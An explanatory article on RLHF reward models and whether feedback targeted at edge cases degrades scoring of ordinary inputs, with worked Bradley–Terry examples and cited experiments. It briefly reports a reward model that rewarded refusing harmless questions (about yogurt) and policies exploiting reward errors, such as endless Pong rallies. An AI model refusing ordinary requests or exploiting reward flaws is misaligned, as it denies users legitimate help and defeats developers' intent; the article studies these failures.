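# Whether reward models trained on edge cases stay accurate on ordinary inputs

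## Reward models and the choice of what to ask people about

A reward model is a machine-learning model that learns from human judgements to score how good a behaviour or response is. Developers use one when nobody can write a formula for what they want, such as a helpful answer or a clean backflip by a simulated robot. A separate system, the policy, produces the behaviour, and training adjusts the policy to score higher. In a chatbot, the policy is the language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

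People can judge only a small share of what a policy does, so developers have to choose what to ask them about. Developers often choose edge cases, which are inputs that are rare in normal use, because the reward model may be wrong on them. After training, the reward model mostly scores ordinary inputs, meaning the situations and responses that a system meets in normal use, in their normal proportions. A correction on an edge case changes parameters that the model also uses for ordinary inputs, so it could improve the scores on those inputs, distort them or leave them unchanged.

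### From comparisons to a score

Raters compare two things more consistently than they grade one thing on a scale. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built their method on comparisons mainly for this reason, and most later work has done the same. Each data point is a preference pair, which consists of two behaviours or responses and a label for the better one. In the 2017 experiments, a rater watched two video clips of one to two seconds each and picked the better one, called a tie or declined to compare. Answers took three to five seconds on average. For language models, the pair is two replies to one prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from a public dataset in which a user asked who the president of South Africa is. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". The other named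 Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the user preferred that answer.

To learn scores from such choices, a reward model needs a rule that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance of preferring A to B depend only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings work the same way: the difference between two players' ratings gives the predicted chance that one beats the other.

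Training then compares the prediction with the rater's actual choice. The Bradley–Terry loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that choice. If the rater picks A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater picks B, it is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Training changes the parameters to lower the total loss over all pairs. Each pair pushes on the gap with a strength equal to the probability that the model gave to the choice the rater did not make. That is 0.27 when the rater picks A and 0.73 when the rater picks B. If the gap were 3 and the rater picked A, it would be only 0.05. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore has much less effect on training than one where the model gave the rater's choice a low probability.

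Raters also make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. This caps every predicted probability at 95% and limits how much one mistaken label can affect the fitted reward model.

Adding 10 to every score changes none of the rule's predictions, so comparisons can only determine differences in reward, as Liu and colleagues point out. A label on two strange responses shows which of them is better, but not how either compares with an ordinary response. That depends on other pairs in the data, or on how the model generalises.

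### Why developers target their questions

The most obvious reason to choose carefully what to ask people about is the cost of labels. Christiano and colleagues got their results with labels on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. They estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. Almost anyone can judge the clips they used, which came from simple video games. Labels are still a bottleneck nearly a decade later. Zhao and Jun (2026) begin *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* with the cost of labels. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) add in *ActiveUltraFeedback* that the expense is worst in fields that need experts and in those with little existing data.

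Random sampling also tends to miss the failures that developers most want to fix. If a failure occurs in one conversation in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 conversations contains one example on average and has about a 37% chance of containing none. One example is too few to train a reward model to recognise the failure, so developers search for more.

Training a policy on a reward model moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, including anything the reward model overrates. Best-of-N sampling, where a system writes N answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the top score, shows the same effect. Suppose 5% of answers have a flaw that the reward model scores so highly that they outscore all the rest. With N = 16, the chance that at least one answer has the flaw is 56%, so the answer the system keeps is flawed more than half the time.

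Full training on the reward can go further, since it changes the policy itself. Liu and colleagues note that the trained policy may come to favour outputs that were rare or absent in the preference data, where the reward model is untested. Christiano and colleagues saw something similar in Pong. When they collected labels only at the beginning of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. Their remedy was to keep collecting labels as the agent's behaviour changed. What counts as ordinary can therefore change during training, as behaviour that was once an edge case becomes normal for the policy.

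### Letting an algorithm choose

Targeted feedback means human judgements collected mainly on edge cases instead of on a random sample. Sometimes people produce the edge cases by hand, for instance by trying to provoke a chatbot into a harmful reply. In active preference learning, an algorithm chooses comparisons from a large pool. It uses a rule called the acquisition function to score how useful a label on each comparison would be, then sends the highest-scoring ones to raters.

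A common acquisition function is ensemble disagreement. Developers train several reward models on different random draws from the same labels and use the spread in their scores to measure uncertainty. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) defines disagreement as p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of models that favour one side of a pair. With three models, a two-to-one split scores 0.22 and a unanimous vote scores 0. Christiano and colleagues used three models and drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they showed to raters. They called the method a crude approximation and thought the algorithm should ideally estimate how valuable each rater's answer would be.

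All three models may agree that two answers are equally good, so a pair can be a close call without any disagreement between the models. A rater's label for such a pair is little better than a coin toss. Liu and colleagues describe another acquisition function, from classical statistics, that favours pairs whose outcome is hard to predict and whose features differ a great deal, so that each label is informative about many other pairs. Melikidze and colleagues tested a rule that picks the pair with the widest range of plausible outcomes. They also proposed DeltaUCB, which picks the pair in which one answer might plausibly beat the other by the most, because they expected a large gap in quality to give a cleaner label than a comparison between two strong answers. Because active methods can choose such different pairs for raters, a result for one may not hold for another.

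### Two directions of distribution shift

Whatever the rule for choosing them, the pairs that raters see no longer look like normal use. This creates a distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model is trained on and those it is used on. Research on reward models has mostly studied shifts in one direction, from familiar training data to unfamiliar inputs. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) took a reward model trained on English summaries and tested it on text machine-translated into French, Spanish and German. Its accuracy fell from 72.3% to 64.4%. Translating only the responses lowered accuracy almost as much, to 65.7%, while translating only the prompts lowered it to 70.3%.

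Targeted feedback raises the opposite question of how well a model that learns from edge cases scores ordinary inputs. The rest of this account uses "transfer back" to mean the effect of targeted feedback on accuracy on ordinary inputs. Transfer back is good if the same features decide both kinds of case, but it may not be if the model picks up a cue that works only among the edge cases.

Refusal is a cue of this sort. When people try to extract something harmful, declining is very often the better reply. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), a reward model trained on the harmlessness half of a dataset from the AI company Anthropic gave high scores to refusals of harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. A different reward model, which was not used to train the policies, penalised the same refusals.

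How much edge-case training can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs depends on what happens to the ordinary data. Suppose a team has 10,000 ordinary preference pairs. It can add 2,000 edge-case pairs and keep everything else, or it can replace 2,000 of the ordinary pairs with edge cases and hold the total at 10,000. If accuracy on ordinary inputs falls after replacing, the loss of ordinary pairs may fully explain the drop, but if it falls after adding, the new pairs themselves probably shifted the scores in the wrong direction. This is a particular risk under misspecification, where no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the true reward everywhere.

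Adding edge cases to the ordinary data changes the training mix less than replacing ordinary data with them, but it still changes it. In this example, edge cases make up a sixth of the training data, when they might be a thousandth of normal use. Developers can offset this with importance weighting, which weights each training example by the ratio of its frequency in use to its frequency in the training data. In the most extreme form of replacing, every label goes to an edge case and the model trains on no ordinary pairs. Experiments on targeted feedback fall at various points along this range, and a good result from adding is weak evidence about replacing.

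### Measuring the effect on ordinary inputs

The most direct measure is accuracy on ordinary comparisons held out of training, meaning the share that the reward model puts in the right order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, warn that accuracy on a benchmark may mislead if its prompts or responses differ from those the policy will actually receive and produce. A benchmark built from real use can still be unrepresentative of it. About 70% of the prompts in *RewardBench 2*, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), come from real conversations with chatbots, but its developers filtered about 3,000 prompts down to 1,865, chose them to be difficult, and gave six subject areas equal weight in the final score. A reward model could therefore get worse at everyday requests without much change in its *RewardBench 2* score.

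Accuracy is also a limited predictor of how a reward model will affect a policy. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and results in best-of-N sampling. The link was much weaker in full training with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, and some top scorers produced poor ones because they had been built from a different base model than the policy. *R-Align* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.366 between accuracy on one benchmark and performance after RLHF. Part of the reason is that accuracy depends only on which of two outputs scores higher, not on the size of the gap. Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model can still train a policy arbitrarily slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the outputs the policy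 is likely to produce. Targeted feedback could shrink or widen the gaps between scores on ordinary inputs without changing accuracy.

One can instead train a policy on the reward and watch how it behaves on ordinary inputs. This comes closest to what users would notice, and it catches problems like the yogurt refusals, but a policy can behave well even under a damaged reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a simplified kind of policy, that wrong rewards on outputs with a very low starting probability have almost no effect on training. For the guarantee to hold, that probability must be exponentially smaller the longer training runs. So an error that stays hidden in a short run may surface in a longer one, or with a different starting policy. Good behaviour by one policy is therefore only indirect evidence about the reward model.

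The same datasets can rank in opposite orders on the two measures. Melikidze and colleagues included a simple method that always pairs an answer from a small language model with one from a large model of the same family. Policies trained directly on those pairs gained an average of 0.137 over four benchmarks, the most of any method in that comparison, while policies trained on randomly chosen pairs gained 0.046. Reward models trained on the same small-and-large pairs gained 0.100 on RewardBench 2, compared with 0.278 for random pairs.

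Both measures need a baseline, and the most informative is a reward model trained on the same number of randomly chosen labels. Without it, an improvement might show only that more data helps. Comparing against this baseline tests the effect of replacing random labels with targeted ones. The result can depend on the number of labels, however. *Loss-Based Active Learning for Neural Abstractive Summarization* (2026) studied a related task, choosing documents for training a summarisation model, and found that the advantage of active selection shrank as the number of documents grew. In one set-up, random sampling was the quickest method to reach 90% of full performance, needing 1,600 examples.

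Two ways of choosing examples can use the same number of labels but differ in running time. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), active selection took about twenty times as long per round as random choice. A model trained on targeted examples can also tie with one trained on random examples on a mixed test set while being better on rare cases and worse on common ones. Detecting this difference requires separate scores for ordinary inputs and edge cases.

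## How feedback on rare cases changes the reward elsewhere: a worked example

Suppose the reward for an answer depends only on x, the number of examples it gives. Readers like examples up to a point, so the true reward is r(x) = x up to x = 2 and 4 − x beyond it. Answers with 0, 1, 2 and 3 examples therefore have true rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 1. In normal use nearly every answer has no examples or one, so the ordinary preference pairs compare x = 0 with x = 1. The edge pairs compare x = 2 with x = 3. Raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the true rewards differ by 1 in both kinds of pair, so raters choose one example over none in 73.1% of cases and three over two in 26.9%.

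The developer has good reason to ask about the edge pairs, because ordinary pairs show only that reward rises with x. A straight line fitted to them assigns a score of 10 to an answer with ten examples, when its true reward is −6. A policy trained on that score would keep adding examples.

### One slope for both regions

The simplest reward model has one parameter, the slope w, and scores an answer with x examples as wx. It is misspecified because the true reward rises until x = 2 and then falls, which a straight line cannot do. The two answers in a pair always differ by one example, so their scores differ by w in both ordinary and edge pairs. The model therefore gives both kinds of pair the same probability, σ(w), that a rater picks the answer with more examples, where σ is the logistic function used in the Bradley–Terry rule.

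Let p be the share of edge pairs in the training data. Training settles where the pushes from all the labels cancel out:

(1 − p)(0.731 − σ(w)) + p(0.269 − σ(w)) = 0

which gives

σ(w) = 0.731(1 − p) + 0.269p

| Share of edge pairs, p | Predicted chance of choosing 1 over 0 | Slope, w | Order of the ordinary pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 1.00 | correct |
| 0.1 | 68% | 0.78 | correct |
| 0.25 | 62% | 0.47 | correct |
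| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | tied |
| 0.75 | 38% | −0.47 | reversed |
| 1 | 27% | −1.00 | reversed |

Every edge pair shrinks the gap between 0 and 1, but accuracy on ordinary pairs stays perfect until p reaches 0.5, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would see no warning. Above 0.5, the model gets every ordinary pair wrong.

More labels do not help, because the formula uses the share of edge pairs, not their number. For the same reason, keeping all the ordinary data gives only partial protection. In the earlier example of 10,000 ordinary pairs, adding 2,000 edge pairs lowers w to 0.64, and replacing 2,000 ordinary pairs with edge pairs lowers it only a little further, to 0.57.

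Sharing a parameter can also be useful. If the true reward kept rising beyond 2, an edge pair would carry exactly the same information about w as an ordinary pair, and what the model learned from it would transfer perfectly to ordinary inputs. The harm in this example arises because the model cannot represent the true reward's change of direction.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves a general version of this result. Minimising the Bradley–Terry loss is equivalent to minimising the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true preference probabilities and the model's. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and the average weights each pair by how often the dataset compares it. A model that cannot match every probability therefore trades off its errors according to the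 mix of pairs in training, even if it is used on a very different mix.

### A separate slope for each region

The model now has a second feature, max(0, x − 2), which is zero up to x = 2 and then rises with x. The score becomes w1·x + w2·max(0, x − 2), so the slope is w1 below 2 and w1 + w2 above it. Setting w1 = 1 and w2 = −2 reproduces the true reward exactly, so this model is well specified.

Ordinary pairs now determine w1, and edge pairs determine w1 + w2. Given enough labels on both kinds of pairs, the fit recovers the true reward in both regions, regardless of the share of edge pairs. It also ranks 2 above 1, a comparison no rater saw, because the two features join the regions.

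There don't need to be many ordinary pairs. With ten, the raters' random choices have about a 3% chance of reversing the ordinary preference and a 7% chance of producing a tie. With 100, the chance of either is below one in 100,000.

Labels on the edge pairs alone determine only that w1 + w2 = −1. The true weights (1, −2) satisfy this equation, but so do infinitely many others, and the training procedure determines which the developer gets. The solution with the lowest sum of squared weights is (−0.5, −0.5), which gradient descent reaches if both weights start at zero. This model fits the edge pairs perfectly, but it gives 1 a lower score than 0 and a 38% chance of being chosen.

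Starting from a model that already ranks ordinary pairs correctly helps only a little. Each edge pair changes both weights by the same amount, so training that starts at (1, 0) ends at (0, −1). The model then gives 0 and 1 the same score, so it has lost its preference on ordinary pairs.

Pukdee and colleagues showed that if some Bradley–Terry model can represent the true preferences, the best fit recovers them for essentially every comparison that occurs in the training data. The result does not cover comparisons that never occur there.

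When ordinary pairs are present and the model is well specified, extra edge cases can reduce the average error in use. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, studied how fast that error falls as labels accumulate. For models with a smooth loss and a single best fit, and given enough data, they bounded the excess loss in use by a multiple of

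Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹) / n

where n is the number of labels. I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices for the training data and for use, which measure how precisely each mix of inputs pins down the parameters. Ge and colleagues also proved that no other method can do better in the worst case, except by a constant factor.

In the example, the trace works out as (1 − q)/(1 − p) + q/p, where q is the share of edge pairs in use. The first term is the error on ordinary pairs and the second is the error on edge pairs. Take q = 1%:

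| Share of edge pairs in training | Ordinary term | Edge term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (random sampling) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 9% | 1.09 | 0.11 | 1.20 |
| 50% | 1.98 | 0.02 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 9.90 | 0.01 | 9.91 |

Raising the edge share to 9% cuts total error by 40% but increases error on ordinary pairs by 9%. A 50% share gives the same total error as random sampling, with twice the error on ordinary pairs and a fiftieth of the error on edge pairs. These figures assume a fixed number of labels. If the developer keeps every ordinary pair and adds edge pairs, the error on ordinary pairs does not change in this model.

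### Importance weighting

The one-slope model needs a different remedy, importance weighting. Suppose edge pairs make up half of its training pairs but 1% of normal use. Each ordinary pair then gets a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, and each edge pair gets 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The weighted data have the same mix as normal use, and w rises from 0 to 0.98.

Weighting shifts the error onto the edge cases, where the model now ranks 3 above 2 almost as confidently as if nobody had labelled an edge pair. This does the least harm on average, but it may not suit a developer who collected edge cases because failures on them are serious.

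Weighting also makes the fit noisier, since a few heavily weighted labels do most of the work. The effective sample size measures this loss. It is the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

In the example, the effective sample size is 51% of the actual number of pairs, so 10,000 pairs count as about 5,100. If 90% of the training pairs were edge pairs, each ordinary pair would need a weight of 9.9, and the effective sample size would fall to 10% of the actual number. If all the training pairs were edge pairs, there would be no ordinary pairs to weight.

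The theory comes from *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000). Covariate shift means that the mix of inputs changes while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. The example meets this condition because raters choose 1 over 0 in 73% of cases, no matter how rare ordinary pairs are in the data. If raters applied a stricter standard in sessions full of edge cases, the condition would fail and these weights would not correct the problem.

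Shimodaira found that under covariate shift, with a large enough sample, the best weight for a misspecified model is the full ratio of frequencies used above. For a correctly specified model, equal weights are best. With a moderate sample, the best weights lie in between, because reducing noise is worth some remaining bias. Raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1 is one way to get these intermediate weights. In the example, a power of 0.5 gives a slope of 0.79 and an effective sample of 60%.

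Ge and colleagues extended both halves of this result to finite samples. They proved that unweighted training is optimal for well-specified models, and that weighting is optimal in certain worst cases for misspecified models if the weights have an upper limit.

### Why weights may do little in large networks

Weights of 1.98 and 0.02 do not change the best fit of the two-slope model. Ordinary pairs alone determine one slope and edge pairs alone determine the other, so there is no trade-off between fitting the two groups. Such weights often make little difference to the best fit of a large neural network too. Real preference data seldom repeat a pair exactly, so a network with enough parameters can fit every label, including the mistaken ones.

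Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 pictures of each, weighting either class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights changed how many pictures the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, this effect had almost disappeared. On an average test picture, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. Flipping 5% of the training labels made little difference, because the networks fitted the wrong labels too.

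The explanation comes from theory on linear models. Once a linear model classifies all its training data correctly, it can keep lowering the logistic loss by scaling up its scores. As the scores grow, the examples nearest the decision boundary account for most of the remaining loss, and training moves the boundary as far from them as possible. The boundary's final position depends on where those examples lie, not on how heavily each one is weighted.

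The argument plausibly carries over to reward models because the Bradley–Terry loss is a logistic loss. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) notes that the reported failures of weighting all involved losses of this type, whose penalty on a correct answer shrinks exponentially as the margin grows. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites earlier findings that weighting affects larger models less than smaller ones.

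Weights do change the course of training. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) analysed linear models on separable data and found that weights affect how quickly training converges. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four classes of images, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network separated the two common classes by step 40 but the two rare ones only at step 183. With weights, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, training ends at the same point with or without weights.

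A developer who fine-tunes briefly may therefore still get some benefit. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle, but they noted that practitioners usually fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four passes. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, also restored part of the effect, but the strength of the correction then depends on the size of a penalty that developers normally set for other reasons.

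When Byrd and Lipton removed training pictures from one class, the networks assigned more test images to the other class, and weighting the examples did not undo the imbalance. For a large reward model, changing the actual mix of ordinary and edge pairs may therefore be more dependable than reweighting it, though Byrd and Lipton tested classifiers, not reward models.

### Bias when an algorithm picks the examples

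To set the weights described so far, the developer has to know how common each kind of pair is in use. In active learning, nobody has sorted the pool into ordinary and edge cases. If the pool is a fair sample of normal use, the developer can instead calculate the weights from the probability with which the algorithm picked each example.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived the correction. Suppose the pool has N examples and the algorithm picks M of them. It tends to pick hard ones, so the average loss on its picks overstates the average loss on the pool. Their preferred estimator, called LURE, multiplies the loss on the m-th pick by

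v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1]

where q is the probability that the algorithm gave to that example at that moment. Random picking makes every weight equal to 1. With 1,000 picks from a pool of 10,000, a first pick that was ten times as likely as under random choice gets a weight of 0.19. One that was half as likely gets 1.90.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that the weighted average is unbiased if every example still in the pool has some chance of being selected. The proof also requires that the model be fixed independently of the labelled examples. A rule that always picks the highest-scoring examples breaks the first condition, but the algorithm can easily meet it by occasionally picking at random or by turning its scores into probabilities.

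Correcting the bias did not always produce a better model. In linear regression, with a straight line fitted to curved data, the corrected weights clearly reduced the error on the whole population. Farquhar and colleagues then trained a network with about 80,000 parameters on images of handwritten digits, using unbalanced classes and some wrong labels. The correction gave better estimates of the loss, but models trained with it did slightly worse on test images. When they varied the data and the network, correcting the bias gave results similar to or slightly worse than leaving it alone.

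Their explanation is that two biases partly cancel. A flexible model fits its own training examples too well, which makes its training loss too low. Active selection favours hard examples, which makes the training loss too high. Removing only the second bias leaves nothing to offset the first. A straight line hardly overfits, so the selection bias was the larger problem in that case.

This makes uncorrected active selection less worrying for large reward models than the one-slope example suggests, at least when labels are few. It is weaker evidence about ordinary inputs, because the experiments measured average performance over the whole test population.

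Farquhar and colleagues recommend the correction more readily for highly unbalanced data and for models that overfit little. They also recommend it for evaluation, where overfitting to the labelled examples is not an issue. A team whose test labels all come from an active-learning algorithm can use these weights to estimate how well a finished reward model performs in normal use, as long as the algorithm gave every ordinary pair some chance of selection.

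### From a wrong reward to a wrong policy

A reward model can fit its training data perfectly and still train a bad policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes theoretical work by Fluri and colleagues showing that, under distribution shift, a reward model with a small training error can still lead to large regret. Regret is the difference between the best true reward a policy could earn and the true reward the trained policy earns.

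The two-slope model trained only on edge pairs has weights of (−0.5, −0.5), so it scores answers with 0, 1, 2 and 3 examples at 0, −0.5, −1 and −2. These scores give the right probability for every pair in its training data. But a policy that maximises the score gives no examples and earns a true reward of 0, the lowest of the four answers, when it could have earned 2.

How bad this can get depends on how well the training data cover what the policy does. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, proved an upper limit for rewards between 0 and 1:

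error in the policy's average reward ≤ C × root-mean-square error of the reward model in training

The coverage coefficient C is the square root of the average squared importance weight, so C² is the inverse of the effective-sample fraction. The 51% in the example corresponds to C = 1.4. With 90% edge pairs, C is 3.1. The theorem requires that C is finite and that the training distribution includes everything the policy can produce. Training on edge cases alone violates this requirement, so the bound does not apply.

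The result has limited practical use because Tang and colleagues measure the training error against the true reward, which preference labels do not directly reveal, and because C is only an upper limit on how much the error can grow. The actual error may be far smaller. Their analysis separates a shift in prompts from a shift in responses, and the overall coefficient is at most the product of the coefficients for the two shifts. Edge cases that combine unusual prompts with unusual responses can therefore leave ordinary use much less well covered than either change alone.

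Poor coverage can do harm even when every type of comparison appears in the data. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) constructs a case in which only one comparison links two of the options, and its label may be wrong by chance. A policy that maximizes the best-fitting reward then falls short of the optimum by more than 0.1 on average. The shortfall of a pessimistic policy, which marks down options whose reward is uncertain, shrinks to zero as the amount of data grows.

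Ackermann and colleagues used importance weighting to repair a reward model during policy training. Their familiar data are responses from the starting policy, which changes during training. They assume the reward model is misspecified, so the best parameters for the old responses are generally not the best for the new ones, even with unlimited labels. Similarly, the one-slope model has a different best w for every mix of pairs.

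Their method refits the reward model without new labels, weighting each existing pair by how much more likely its two responses are under the current policy than under the starting policy. This requires the probability of every response under both policies, which is available when a known language model wrote the responses but is not on record for human-written edge cases.

They proved that the refitted model approaches the best possible one for the current policy as labels accumulate. The theorem assumes that the loss on a pair never exceeds a constant B and that no weight exceeds W. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess loss is at most

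4W × (complexity of the model class) + W·B·√(2 ln(2/δ) / N)

where N is the number of labelled pairs. The complexity term is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random noise and shrinks as N grows. Both terms are proportional to W. Going from half edge pairs to 90% raises the largest weight in the worked example from 1.98 to 9.9, and it would take 25 times as many labels to bring the second term back down. The theorem concerns the reward model only, and Ackermann and colleagues say that the policy may still not reach the optimum.

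Weighting worked well in a toy task whose reward model was a network with only four hidden units. Three rounds of refitting brought the policy close to the optimum, while standard training stalled. For language models, the raw weights were too noisy, so Ackermann and colleagues flattened them by raising them to the power 0.001. A response pair that has become a million times more likely then gets a weight of only 1.014.

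The policies still improved. On a summarisation task with a one-billion-parameter model, a larger reward model used in place of human judges scored the policy's summary above a reference summary 62.9% of the time after standard PPO and 73.6% after three rounds of the new method. But the method also changes the penalty for moving away from a reference policy, by making the latest policy the new reference each round. In a separate single-run comparison, PPO scored 59.6%. Moving the reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%. Two rounds of the full method reached 68.6%, and three reached 71.7%. Most of the two-round gain therefore came from moving the reference, and the refitted reward model and other changes added only about one percentage point.

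## Questions chosen by model disagreement in games and simulated robots

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested ensemble disagreement on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. While the policy trained, their system repeatedly sent clips of the policy's behaviour to a rater and refitted the reward model to the answers.

Simulated robots trained on 700 labels from a person did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. One robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 labels, which took less than an hour to collect. Atari games were harder. Agents trained on 3,300 labels from a simulated rater that always picked the clip with the higher true reward came close to the level of true-reward training in Pong and BeamRider, but agents in Breakout and Space Invaders never reached it.

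Christiano and colleagues repeated the experiments with randomly chosen pairs, keeping everything else the same, including the three reward models. They used the simulated rater, with 700 labels and five runs for each robotics task and about 5,500 labels and three runs for each game. In some tasks, choosing by disagreement produced worse policies than choosing at random. They measured the policies' true reward, so the result does not show whether the reward model became less accurate on ordinary states or whether it learned little from the chosen labels.

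The endless Pong rallies described earlier came from another of these tests, which used labels only from the start of training. As the policy improved, it reached states that the early clips did not contain. A beginner at Pong often misses the ball and rarely scores, so those clips probably showed many lost points and few winning ones.

In the normal procedure, Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of the robotics labels from an untrained policy and the rest at a gradually falling rate. In the Atari games, they also trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new labels would have enough influence on it. This works like a crude form of importance weighting, in which labels on old behaviour eventually get a weight of zero.

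On most of the games, human labels did about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse, and often only matched the results from 40% fewer simulated labels. Christiano and colleagues suggested that this might be due to human error, inconsistency between raters, or the uneven rate at which people worked, which could concentrate the labels in narrow parts of the game.

### Six selection rules on a four-legged robot

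Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) used *B-Pref*, a set of robotics tasks with simulated raters, to compare more ways of choosing questions. Some of the raters imitate human failings. One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and another gives more weight to the end of a clip. They compared the selection rules on only one task, in which a four-legged robot learns to walk, with budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 labels and ten runs for each rule.

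The robot learned with PEBBLE, a method from the same year that stores the agent's past behaviour in a replay buffer and draws clips from it. Lee and colleagues tried these rules for choosing pairs:

- **Random:** every pair in the buffer is equally likely.
- **Disagreement:** the predictions of three reward models vary the most.
- **Entropy:** the prediction of a single reward model is closest to 50%.
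- **Coverage:** the chosen pairs are spread as widely as possible over the recorded behaviour.
- **Two combinations:** disagreement or entropy produces a shortlist, and coverage picks from it.

Choosing questions by disagreement or by entropy led to the best policies. Coverage, which spreads the questions widely, did no better than random choice and took longer to compute. Its algorithm selects pairs that are far from those already chosen, which tends to favour unusual movements whether or not the reward model is uncertain about them.

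Lee and colleagues also counted ties. One of their raters declared a tie when the true rewards of two clips differed by less than 10% of the current policy's average reward over a clip of that length. Choosing questions by disagreement or entropy produced more ties than the other rules did, but the robot still walked better. A tie label is informative, unlike a forced choice between two equally good clips, because it gives a lower Bradley–Terry loss to models that score the clips equally than to models that score them far apart.

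This result favors disagreement more than the mixed 2017 result did, but it comes from one robot. Lee and colleagues concluded that the effects of design choices varied with the task.

### Questions about behaviour the policy has left behind

Even when uncertainty-based rules beat random choice, the margin was often small. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argued that the chosen clips often show states the current policy no longer visits. Labeling such a clip may improve the reward model on average over all possible states but barely improve the policy. They called this problem query-policy misalignment.

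Hu and colleagues illustrated this with an agent that had to cross a square from the point (1, 1) to the point (10, 10), moving at most one unit in each direction per step. The rater gave eight labels in total, on clips of five steps each. When they mapped the clips chosen by disagreement, these mostly fell outside the area the policy was visiting.

The randomly chosen clips also came from the replay buffer. A random draw from the buffer is a fair sample of the agent's history, which can differ greatly from its current behaviour. The random baseline in these experiments is therefore not a sample of ordinary inputs.

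Choosing questions by disagreement may make the mismatch worse, because reward models trained on the same labels tend to agree where there are many labels and differ where there are few. PEBBLE also trains the agent, before it has any labels, to reach as many different states as possible. This puts a lot of strange movement in the buffer, and the reward models are likely to disagree about it.

As a remedy, Hu and colleagues proposed asking only about recent behaviour. On most tasks they drew clips from the last 10 trajectories instead of the last 100, chose pairs at random, and used a single reward model. Their full method, QPA, also takes half of the data for training the policy's estimates of long-term reward from these recent trajectories, and it creates 20 shorter pairs from each labelled pair of clips to train the reward model.

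Hu and colleagues compared QPA with PEBBLE and SURF, which both choose questions by disagreement. SURF, the later of the two, extends PEBBLE by shortening clips to get more training data and by adding labels that the reward model predicts with high confidence. The table gives the average true reward over five runs.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
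| Walker, walking | 60 | 205 | 544 | 672 | 949 |
| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Walker, walking | 150 | 571 | 830 | 862 | 949 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped, running | 600 | 167 | 342 | 404 | 660 |
| Quadruped, running | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |

QPA had the highest average of the three in every row, but the choice of questions explains only part of its lead. SURF is the fairer comparison because, like QPA, it gets extra training data from each label. On the walking task with 100 labels, QPA leads PEBBLE by 414 points and SURF by 192. With 150 labels, its lead over SURF falls to 32 points, which is small compared with QPA's standard deviation of 128 between runs.

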